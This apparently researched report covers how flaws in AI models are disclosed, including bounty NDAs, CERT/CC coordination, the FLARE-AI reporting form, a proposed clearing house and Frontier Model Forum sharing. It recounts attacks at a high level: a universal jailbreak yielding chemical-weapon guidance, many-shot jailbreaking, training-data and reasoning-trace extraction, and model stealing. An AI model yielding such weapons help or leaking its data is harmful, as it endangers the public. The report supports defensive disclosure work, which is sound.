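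The models or the screening may have improved between May and November. But readers can't answer Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms from a list that omits rejected findings, however carefully Anthropic hashes each entry. Anthropic can answer it by publishing totals that include those findings, which wouldn't expose any unpatched software. Schneier and Lie wanted disclosure of such totals to be mandatory, with independent auditors to check them.

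### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, access to the model for defensive work. At the launch, Anthropic said that partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able", and promised a public report within 90 days.

Quartz (2026) reports that Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic denied that there was a specific Glasswing NDA, but confirmed that its agreements with partners contained confidentiality protections. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners had asked for these protections because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them.

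These are sensible reasons for confidentiality, but the terms also affected organisations outside the programme. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones if it finds a vulnerability in software they also use. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he wrote (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He accepted that partners should vet whom they told.

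In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. They may now tell other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, as long as they follow the norms of responsible disclosure.

People disagree about why Anthropic changed the terms. Its spokesperson said the programme had matured. Gottheimer's office credited his letter, but American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* notes that Anthropic had told partners of the change in the days before he released the letter. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology told Security Boulevard she thought pressure from a competing OpenAI programme was a likelier cause (*Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings*, 2026).

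Press accounts of the original terms mention no end date. The secrecy lasted about five weeks, which is shorter than many ordinary embargoes. The main problem was that a small hospital had no way of knowing in April how long it would last, because that depended on when Anthropic and its partners chose to change the agreements.

The partners' reasons for secrecy also had no natural end. There is less reason to hide a vulnerability once users have the patch, but a company that fears becoming a target may be just as afraid a year later. A fixed date would have forced the two sides to reconsider, and partners could still have asked to keep their identities secret for longer than their findings. Some might have refused to join on those terms, but the partners' acceptance of the looser rules in May suggests that most would have agreed.

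The new terms allow partners to share findings but don't require it. Zhang called this discretion a "major gray area", because no law or industry convention defines how a partner should use it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that partners still learn what the model has found before everyone else.

Responsible-disclosure norms offer little help when a partner finds a vulnerability in its own product, because no outsider is waiting to publish it on a set date. Anthropic's ledger doesn't cover these findings either. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and Anthropic had published only totals and a few examples. A utility that relies on a partner's product will probably learn of a vulnerability in it only when the partner decides to disclose it.

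## Where AI flaws are reported and who coordinates

The vulnerabilities in Anthropic's ledger are in ordinary software, whose maintainers usually expect security reports. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may struggle to get anyone to accept the report. Suppose that in August 2026, a researcher who doesn't work for an AI company finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The jailbreak gets each model to give detailed help with making chemical weapons. She wants all five companies to block it before she publishes an account of it.

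### Which AI companies accept reports

Someone who finds an AI flaw would normally start with the company's disclosure policy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for these policies at 264 companies. To avoid firms that advertise AI but barely use it, they drew their sample from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file where websites list their security contacts. They found a policy at 168 companies and no reporting channel at the other 96, or 36%. Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI-related risks in their policies.

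The 36% figure includes many companies that build tools around AI but don't offer their own model. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products. Of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. The researcher's five companies are all model providers, so what they accept matters more to her than whether they have a channel.

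Policies that mention AI often leave out jailbreaks. Of these policies, 90% covered model extraction, in which somebody copies a model by querying it, and 71% covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Only 27% covered jailbreaks. Companies more readily accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities, where the attacker steals from the company or its customers. The victim of a jailbreak is often someone else, so Schneier's old point that vendors don't bear the cost of their flaws applies even more strongly.

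Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical attacks. The database depends on what journalists and users notice, and a shocking chatbot answer is easier to notice than a stolen model. Still, the comparison suggests that company policies leave out many of the failures that are publicly reported.

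In a second survey, reported in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems before building their own. The 12 belonged to AI developers, security coordinators and databases of AI failures. One system's reporting form had 7 fields and another's had 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations.

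A company may have a process for sharing reports without using it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors. Only Google and CERT/CC asked on their forms whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to. The other recipients might not learn from their forms that they had a deadline.

The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe and were commenting on prototypes of a tool that the researchers wanted them to use, so their answers are more useful as design advice than as a measure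 of how often reporting fails.

### Five companies and their terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the terms for reporting jailbreaks as they stood in August 2026. Both would benefit from better reporting channels, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. But readers can check most of their complaints against the companies' published terms.

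| Company and type of jailbreak | Where an outsider can report it | When the outsider may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Bounty, after acceptance and an NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open programme, unpaid, no NDA | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Bounty, after acceptance and an NDA | Only with OpenAI's consent |
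| Google: all types | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI: all types | Safety email address | No agreed terms |
| Meta: all types | Excluded from its disclosure programme | No agreed terms |

Nine systems in the survey allow public disclosure, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's forms for general security vulnerabilities. The NDAs in the table apply to separate bounties for jailbreaks that help with weapons, and the researcher's finding falls under those bounties.

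A researcher who has found a jailbreak could apply to the Anthropic and OpenAI bounties. If Anthropic accepts her first, she signs an NDA that forbids her to discuss her findings outside the programme, even after the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether she could then report the same jailbreak to OpenAI. A cautious researcher would contact the other companies before signing, but three of the five companies give her hardly anyone to contact.

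If both bounties reject her, or she refuses the NDAs, neither company offers another official way to report this kind of jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to use personal contacts to get their findings noticed. Even FAR.AI, which has such contacts, reports that companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide for themselves when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, and the company may have acted without telling him, but a finder who gets no substantive reply can't tell whether publication would endanger anybody.

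Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which could help somebody prove negligence later. The motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's behaviour.

Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Anthropic opened it on HackerOne, a bounty platform, after restoring public access to Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report, and reporters are free to tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced the model offline over its cyber capabilities.

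The programme still leaves the publication date to be agreed, and its terms, as described, include no deadline. Anthropic does set deadlines when it reports vulnerabilities to other vendors.

Some of these terms may have changed since August, as companies revise them often. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI-related provisions in the policies they traced through web archives and platform records. A researcher with a jailbreak that still works should check each company's current terms before sending anything.

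### Secrecy without an end date

An embargo with an end date would keep a jailbreak secret until it is fixed just as well as an indefinite NDA, so only dangers that remain after the fix could justify making the NDA indefinite.

Some AI findings remain dangerous after the flaw is fixed. Text that a jailbroken model produced about a chemical weapon is as dangerous after the fix as before, and the prompts may still work on another company's model. Software disclosure has no close equivalent to the problem of dangerous text, since a description of a bug is of little use against a patched computer.

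But these dangers justify withholding only the outputs and the prompts, not the fact that a jailbreak existed, how long the company took to block it, or what kind of safeguard failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

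The exception for other developers seems the more urgent of the two, because a delay in telling them leaves their models open to the same jailbreak. Delaying publication harms users only indirectly, by weakening the pressure on the first company. Developers exchange some findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but a researcher can't assume that her report will reach everyone it affects.

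NDAs may also reduce the number of reports. When OpenAI launched a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, most comments on Hacker News were critical, and one person with relevant skills wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". People who comment on such launches are not a representative sample of jailbreakers, and nobody has published figures on how many stay away. Those who do can still post their jailbreaks on social media, as many jailbreakers already do, which leaves the company no time to prepare.

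### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google's exclusion is partial. Longpre and colleagues found that its AI bounty accepts three of the four types of prompt attack it recognises, but sends problems with a model's content elsewhere. Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on reporting tools inside its products instead.

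Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some fixes are quick, because certain methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried the reporting tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and can't explain how the jailbreak works. On the legal complaint form, users are asked why the content was unlawful and told that submitting the form doesn't guarantee any action.

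Google and its critics may be describing different repairs. Making a model that nobody can jailbreak is a long-term problem that no developer has solved, but blocking one reported jailbreak can be much faster. Software vendors similarly patch individual memory errors every month without having eliminated memory errors in general.

Even if every repair were slow, that would justify a longer deadline, and Google would still need the report to begin work. Volume would be a better reason to exclude jailbreaks, because a company that invited reports of every rude or mildly unsafe answer could face a queue like those of the open-source maintainers. It could avoid most of these reports by accepting only universal jailbreaks and those that help with the most dangerous subjects, as the Anthropic and OpenAI bounties roughly do.

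### Legal protection for researchers

The researcher may have broken five sets of rules before she reports anything, because companies' usage policies generally forbid people to seek harmful outputs. Testing whether a model will help with chemical weapons involves seeking such outputs. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, warns that broad readings of terms of service can also deter researchers, for example where the terms ban automated data collection.

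A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. These add up to about 54 policies, so only about a fifth of the 264 companies had made this promise in writing.

A company's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. Companies often limit it to research that their programme accepts, and most programmes exclude jailbreaks. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher testing one jailbreak on models from five companies needs five safe harbours, and her legal risk depends on the one that protects her least.

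In July 2026, security agencies from the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on running a disclosure programme, including template safe-harbour language (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). Developers of hosted models could follow it, because it is for online service providers as well as software makers (WaterISAC, *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, 2026). But the guidance concerns software vulnerabilities, and a company that adopted the safe-harbour wording could still exclude jailbreaks.

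If an image model produces sexual material involving children, possessing the evidence or sending it to the developer may be a crime, and no company can waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this. Their own form begins with a question about such material. If the reporter answers yes, the form directs them to specialist authorities and blocks the normal submission.

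### How CERT/CC handles jailbreaks

CERT/CC has coordinated jailbreak reports. It notified OpenAI of one on 16 December 2024. In the public note, Christopher Cullen credited Dave Kuszmar with finding the jailbreak and reported that OpenAI had mitigated it. CERT/CC last updated OpenAI's entry on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notification. That interval matches the disclosure period CERT/CC adopted in 2000, but one case doesn't show that it applies the same period to every jailbreak.

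Like the researcher's case, a later one involved several companies. On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which covered one jailbreak from Kuszmar and another from Jacob Liddle. As Cullen explained, CERT/CC's notes mainly list the affected companies, not their individual products, so a hospital whose chatbot is built on one of those companies' models would have to ask its supplier whether the chatbot was affected.

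To open a case, the researcher fills in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. She can use a pseudonym and ask CERT/CC not to give the companies her contact details. According to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*, she then gets a tracking number, and the report stays pending while the coordinators decide whether to take it. They may ask her questions during this time. If they accept a report sent on 10 August and apply the usual 45 days, she could expect publication on 24 September.

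CERT/CC can tell all five companies for her, and it publishes under its own name, so a company can't keep the jailbreak secret by ignoring her. But CERT/CC can't make a company fix anything, and a company that says it has fixed a jailbreak may be wrong.

In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a complaint of this kind from a researcher who had worked with CERT/CC's parent institute. He said Anthropic had marked his jailbreak as resolved, the same prompts still worked on Claude, and the company hadn't answered his reports. The jailbreak has the same name as one in the April 2025 note. This is one man's allegation, reported second-hand, so it's weak evidence against Anthropic. A coordinator could settle such disputes by repeating the test before closing a case.

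CERT/CC and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now take reports through separate systems. CISA had used CERT/CC's case system, VINCE, since 2020, but moved to its own system, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. CERT/CC still accepts reports through VINCE. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, lists better support for working with several parties among the improvements, but CISA did not answer her questions about the details.

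### Adapting disclosure to AI flaws

CERT/CC's process was designed for software, where a finder can usually show that a bug exists by triggering it once. An AI model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. Developers may also change a hosted model without announcing a new version, so a finder may be unable to reproduce a flaw a few days later.

In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" to deal with such differences. It extends disclosure to safety problems that involve no attacker. Hundreds of people tried the approach that year at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received documents describing the model's purpose and what was in scope. They had to submit statistically valid evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes.

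Reports of AI flaws use statistical evidence in place of a single demonstration. Suppose a developer states that its model answers no more than 1% of a certain type of dangerous request. A tester makes 200 such requests and gets 12 answers, when the expected number is at most two. If the attempts are independent, a model that met the 1% limit would give 12 or more answers in only about one in a million such tests. The tester has therefore shown that the stated limit is wrong, although one answer alone would have proved very little.

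The method needs a developer that states what its model should do, so that testers have a claim to test. The DEF CON event had such a developer, and a vendor that had agreed to take part. It showed that the procedure is workable, but not how a company that never asked for reports would respond.

In 2025 Longpre and another group of co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which contains a standard template for flaw reports and legal wording to protect researchers, both of which companies could adopt. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would route each report to the affected companies and manage the timing of publication. That same year, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published principles for programmes that accept reports of bypassed AI safeguards, drawing on practice in software security.

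### One report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, puts the template into a web form so that the researcher can write one report instead of five or more.

The form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual material about children. She answers no, yes and no, so the form classifies her finding as a vulnerability and shows her the relevant fields. Six fields are required, and she can fill in up to 30. She names the affected models, describes the flaw and says when she intends to publish.

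The software then produces a file that other computer systems can read and, based on her answers, suggests recipients such as developers, coordinators and databases of AI failures. She can remove any of them, or download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default, which leaves less for an intruder to steal. The design also calls for giving public databases less detail than developers, which matters when the report describes a working jailbreak.

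If she selects CERT/CC, the report enters VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's staff and an AI security team at the same institute review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also publish a note and assign the flaw a number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

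Much of this was unfinished at launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the website a demo in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced the file and a list of places to send it. The project had apparently not announced full delivery by early December 2026. The connection to VINCE is the best documented, but because of CISA's move, reports sent there no longer reach CISA as cases to act on.

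For now, the researcher would probably use FLARE-AI to write her report, send it to CERT/CC and contact the companies herself. The form would save her some typing, but whether it gets jailbreaks fixed sooner is unknown. Longpre and colleagues have tested how people use it but haven't yet measured its effect on reporting or repairs.

FLARE-AI also doesn't create an embargo. The report can include her planned publication date, but a company that receives it hasn't agreed to that date or to keep the finding secret. Someone still has to negotiate with all five companies.

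### The proposed clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do that job. It would accept reports all year, grade them against a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited embargo period to fix the jailbreak. Afterwards, the clearing house would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and release statistics on how quickly each model was fixed.

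In July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI has discovered (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Handling flaws in the AI models themselves is a different task. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

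A clearing house for AI flaws would stop any single company from keeping a finding secret forever, which is the worst feature of the present bounties. Researchers would also no longer have to sign an agreement with one company before warning the others. CERT/CC already offers much of this for free. A clearing house would mainly add payments for people who find flaws and specialists who can judge whether a model's answer about a chemical weapon is dangerous.

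Both additions have drawbacks. The clearing house would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, whereas CERT/CC accepts pseudonyms. Identity checks make sense for people handling weapons information, but they would put off some of the jailbreakers who now post anonymously. Company-funded bounties would make the clearing house depend on the firms whose failures it publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing statistics on overruled grades when a company marks its own reports, and the same check would be useful here.

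Security is a harder problem because the clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many models, plus shared data for training safety classifiers, and a single break-in could expose all of it. Telling every company and several government bodies at once would also mean that many people know about a flaw before it is fixed, which made the Spectre embargo fragile. A short embargo would limit the risk, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave specify only a "reasonable time to fix".

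The clearing house would also need a way to deal with companies that don't join. CERT/CC can publish a note about a vendor that never replied, and most of its power comes from that threat. If a clearing house could publish only with its members' agreement, SpaceXAI could ignore it, as it appears to have ignored Barton-Cooper's email.

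## How AI developers share findings before publication

The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want does not exist yet, but AI developers already warn each other about some flaws. In 2023 and 2024 they did this informally, mostly following the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. Since March 2025, six large developers have also shared findings under a standing agreement run by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Nothing the Forum has published commits anyone to tell the public afterwards.

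### Private notice in 2023 and 2024

On 11 July 2023, a researcher noticed that certain prompts made ChatGPT behave strangely. By 31 July, his team had worked out that the model was reproducing long passages of its training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it 90 days later, on 28 November, according to the disclosure statement in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. They also sent early drafts to the makers of five openly available models they had studied, including LLaMA and Mistral.

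OpenAI had patched the flaw before the paper appeared, and a reporter could not repeat the attack on ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But The Decoder's reporter could still trigger the flaw in an OpenAI model offered through Microsoft's cloud service, according to *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. A second company that hosts the same model may need its own update, so some users can remain exposed after the developer's fix even if nobody has downloaded the model.

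In November 2023, researchers built a working attack that recovered part of the inner workings of commercial models from OpenAI and Google. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant worked there. According to the timeline in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its service after the 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published the paper later that month.

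*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack on OpenAI's models that the researchers carried out with the company's permission. They agreed to withhold the sizes of two models even after the embargo on the vulnerability ended. That information would mainly have interested OpenAI's competitors. The paper's impact statement acknowledges that another team had found the same vulnerability at about the same time, so rediscovery was already a real risk for AI flaws before AI models were doing much of the searching.

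On 2 April 2024, Anthropic published a jailbreak that worked on its own models and those of other companies. It had already briefed other developers and some academics in confidence, and had put some protections in place on its own systems while it worked on more. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) doesn't give the date of the briefing, so it is unclear whether competitors had months to prepare or a few days. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of them had fixed their models.

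Anthropic published a jailbreak before it had a complete fix because it wanted more researchers to work on one. It also thought that the jailbreak was simple enough for others to find soon, and that the models of the time didn't pose truly catastrophic risks. It warned that future models might, so by its own reasoning this last reason to publish gets weaker as models improve. Two years later, its bounty for jailbreaks that help with weapons forbids publication without its consent.

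Researchers still notify affected companies privately. In August 2026, a team told the affected AI providers, Microsoft and the model-hosting site Hugging Face about a way to extract the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working for the team, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026).

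A researcher named Green had reported the underlying vulnerability in May and said the providers had not acknowledged any security implications. The second team reported extracting 182 passwords and other credentials from public datasets, and this concrete evidence may explain why it got a better response.

### What the six companies agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At first the Forum helped with individual notices. For example, it put Anthropic in touch with researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all six companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

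The agreement covers flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from). It also covers threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and information about who is behind them. The last category is "capabilities of concern", which a member could use to warn the others that its new model was unexpectedly good at designing a biological weapon, even if nobody had attacked the model and its safeguards worked.

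The Frontier Model Forum limited the agreement to serious risks to public safety and national security, and spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the member companies' experts and lawyers. Members exchange information confidentially, and a recipient may use it only for specified safety and security purposes. These include improving safeguards, testing models and creating training data to close a known safety gap (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). A company that learns of a competitor's weakness may therefore use that knowledge to repair its own model, but not to win the competitor's customers.

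The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories". A jailbreak repository is probably more useful than a single warning, because a developer can test its safeguards against the whole collection and use it to train a safety classifier. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples.

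An outside test by FAR.AI in July 2026 gives some idea of how much the agreement can achieve. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

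SpaceXAI isn't a Forum member, but Google helped found the Forum and had been able to receive competitors' findings for 16 months. Outsiders don't know whether Google received any that mattered, or how Gemini would have performed without them. Still, FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences developers already use. This suggests that the weaker companies lack the will or staff to adopt known defences more than they lack secret information.

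### Why a company might warn its rivals, or not

A warning can help a competitor because models from different developers often share flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier research in which jailbreaks written for one language model also worked on many others. The company that sends the warning gains much less. It has to admit that its safeguards failed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast that their models withstand outside testing.

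Suppose each of the six members finds one jailbreak a year that works on every member's models. Suppose also that a warning saves each recipient $200,000 and costs the sender $100,000 in staff time and embarrassment. The table shows one company's yearly result under these invented figures.

| | The company shares | The company stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The other five share | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
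| The other five stay silent | −$100,000 | $0 |

The company is $100,000 better off if it stays silent, whatever the others do. Economists call the silent company a free rider. But if all six stay silent, each gets nothing instead of $900,000.

The Forum could exclude a free rider, which would cost that company $1 million a year in lost warnings, far more than it saves by staying silent. But the other members can't easily tell whether a company that contributes nothing is hiding its jailbreaks or hasn't found any.

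The table leaves out some motives. If someone used one company's model to carry out an attack, the public and lawmakers might turn against the whole industry, so even a selfish company has a reason to help a careless competitor. But a company that sells safety as a feature may not mind if a competitor's model does badly in tests like FAR.AI's.

The sender can reduce its own risk by fixing its model before telling anyone. This makes sharing more attractive but leaves competitors exposed for longer. If the fix takes three weeks and the jailbreak has a 50% chance of being rediscovered each month, there is a 38% chance that someone else finds it before the other companies hear of it. The Forum hasn't said whether members warn each other before or after fixing their own models.

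Members share more easily when they have a common opponent. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models through "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can report such an attempt without admitting that its safeguards against misuse failed, and all three lose money if the copying succeeds. Their cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they are equally open about jailbreaks.

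### Why competition law matters

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making private deals with each other. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts automatically condemn some such agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm.

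A warning that a certain jailbreak gets past a safety classifier should be fairly safe under this law, since it helps competitors improve their products. The risk grows if the warning also reveals business plans. For example, if a company adds that it will delay its next model until June because of the jailbreak, its competitors learn that they can delay their own releases too.

An embargo could create a bigger antitrust problem if it also delays model releases. If four companies learn of a serious jailbreak and agree that none of them will release a new model until all four have blocked it, the agreement might be good for safety, but it also restricts their output. Felstead sees a considerable risk that courts would automatically condemn a similar arrangement, in which developers contract to pause work after a model fails a safety test. A company that decides by itself to wait runs little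 risk. AI developers can therefore probably agree on when to publish a jailbreak, but should be much more careful about agreeing on when to release their models.

Even a weak competition case can discourage developers from sharing findings. The US Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private companies can all bring such cases, so one agency's promise not to sue wouldn't remove the risk. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

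Felstead suggests new laws modelled on existing frameworks for sharing information. A US law from 2015 already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it is doubtful whether it covers everything the Forum deals with. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that existing protections may not extend to attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, and that the Forum's agreement lacks the legal protection needed for competitively sensitive information.

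The Forum says its arrangements ensure compliance with competition law, but it still wants clearer rules. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about both competition and export-control law (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology abroad, so they could matter more if the Forum began sharing findings with foreign developers.

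### Whether this is an embargo

Under the Forum's agreement, a small group first keeps a flaw secret, as in an embargo. CERT/CC's principles require an embargo to have an end date, but the Forum has not announced one.

| Part of an embargo | What the Forum has made public |
|---|---|
| Who knows the secret | Six member companies |
| What they may do with it | A list of safety and security uses |
| When the secrecy ends | No date or event |
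| Who publishes afterwards | No duty on anyone |
| How outsiders can check | No count of findings shared or fixed |

The confidential terms may be stricter than this. Felstead noted in November 2025 that very few details about how the sharing worked were public. The Forum has since published the permitted uses, but no dates or numbers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

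The Forum has no public rule against a member publishing its own finding, as Anthropic did in 2024. A company could warn the others, give them 30 days and then publish, as in an ordinary embargo, but no member has to. The researchers who studied ChatGPT wanted to publish a paper, so OpenAI could be fairly sure that the secrecy would end. In the Forum, however, the company that knows most about a jailbreak is usually the one it would embarrass.

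A jailbreak could most easily stay secret permanently if an outside researcher reports it through a bounty. The researcher signs an NDA, and the company fixes its model and may then pass the jailbreak to the other five members. All six companies would be safer. But the researcher, the only person with a strong wish to publish, would have promised not to, and nobody outside would learn how long the models had been vulnerable.

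The Frontier Model Forum favors confidentiality partly because it considers some of the material too dangerous to release, which is a convincing reason to withhold a collection of working jailbreaks. It also argues that companies will share less if they fear that sharing could lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. For the same reason, it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legal duties to report incidents, and in May 2026 it told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

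These are good reasons for hiding the jailbreaks and for letting companies speak frankly while a flaw is open, but weaker reasons for hiding totals. The Forum could publish how many serious jailbreaks its members shared in a year and how long the slowest member usually took to fix one. Neither number would help an attacker much. With only six members, outsiders might guess which company was slow, and a company that feared this might share less. A yearly figure covering many jailbreaks would make such guesses harder.

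A raw count could also reward members for submitting trivial jailbreaks, and the Forum worries about burdening members with information of little value. Counting jailbreaks by severity would help. In November 2026, the Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

Permanent secrecy is also hard to keep. If each company had a 0.5% chance of leaking each month, as in the earlier illustration, six companies would have about a 9% chance of a leak in three months, 30% in a year and 66% in three years. A leaked repository would expose many jailbreaks at once, and the damage would depend on how many still worked. This is a reason to measure how quickly members fix the jailbreaks they receive.

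### Who is left out

The Forum was founded to build channels between companies, governments and other interested groups, but so far it shares these findings only among its members. SpaceXAI isn't a member, although Grok's result in FAR.AI's test suggests that it would benefit from the findings. Outside researchers can't use the agreement to send or receive warnings either. A developer outside the Forum may never hear of a jailbreak that its competitors have blocked, whereas the companies left out of the Spectre embargo learned of the flaws when they became public.

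Most developers of leading open-weight models are also outside the Forum. Meta is a member, but Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek are not. In 2023, the researchers who studied ChatGPT sent early drafts to Mistral and the makers of LLaMA, so their informal notice reached a developer that the Forum's agreement does not cover.

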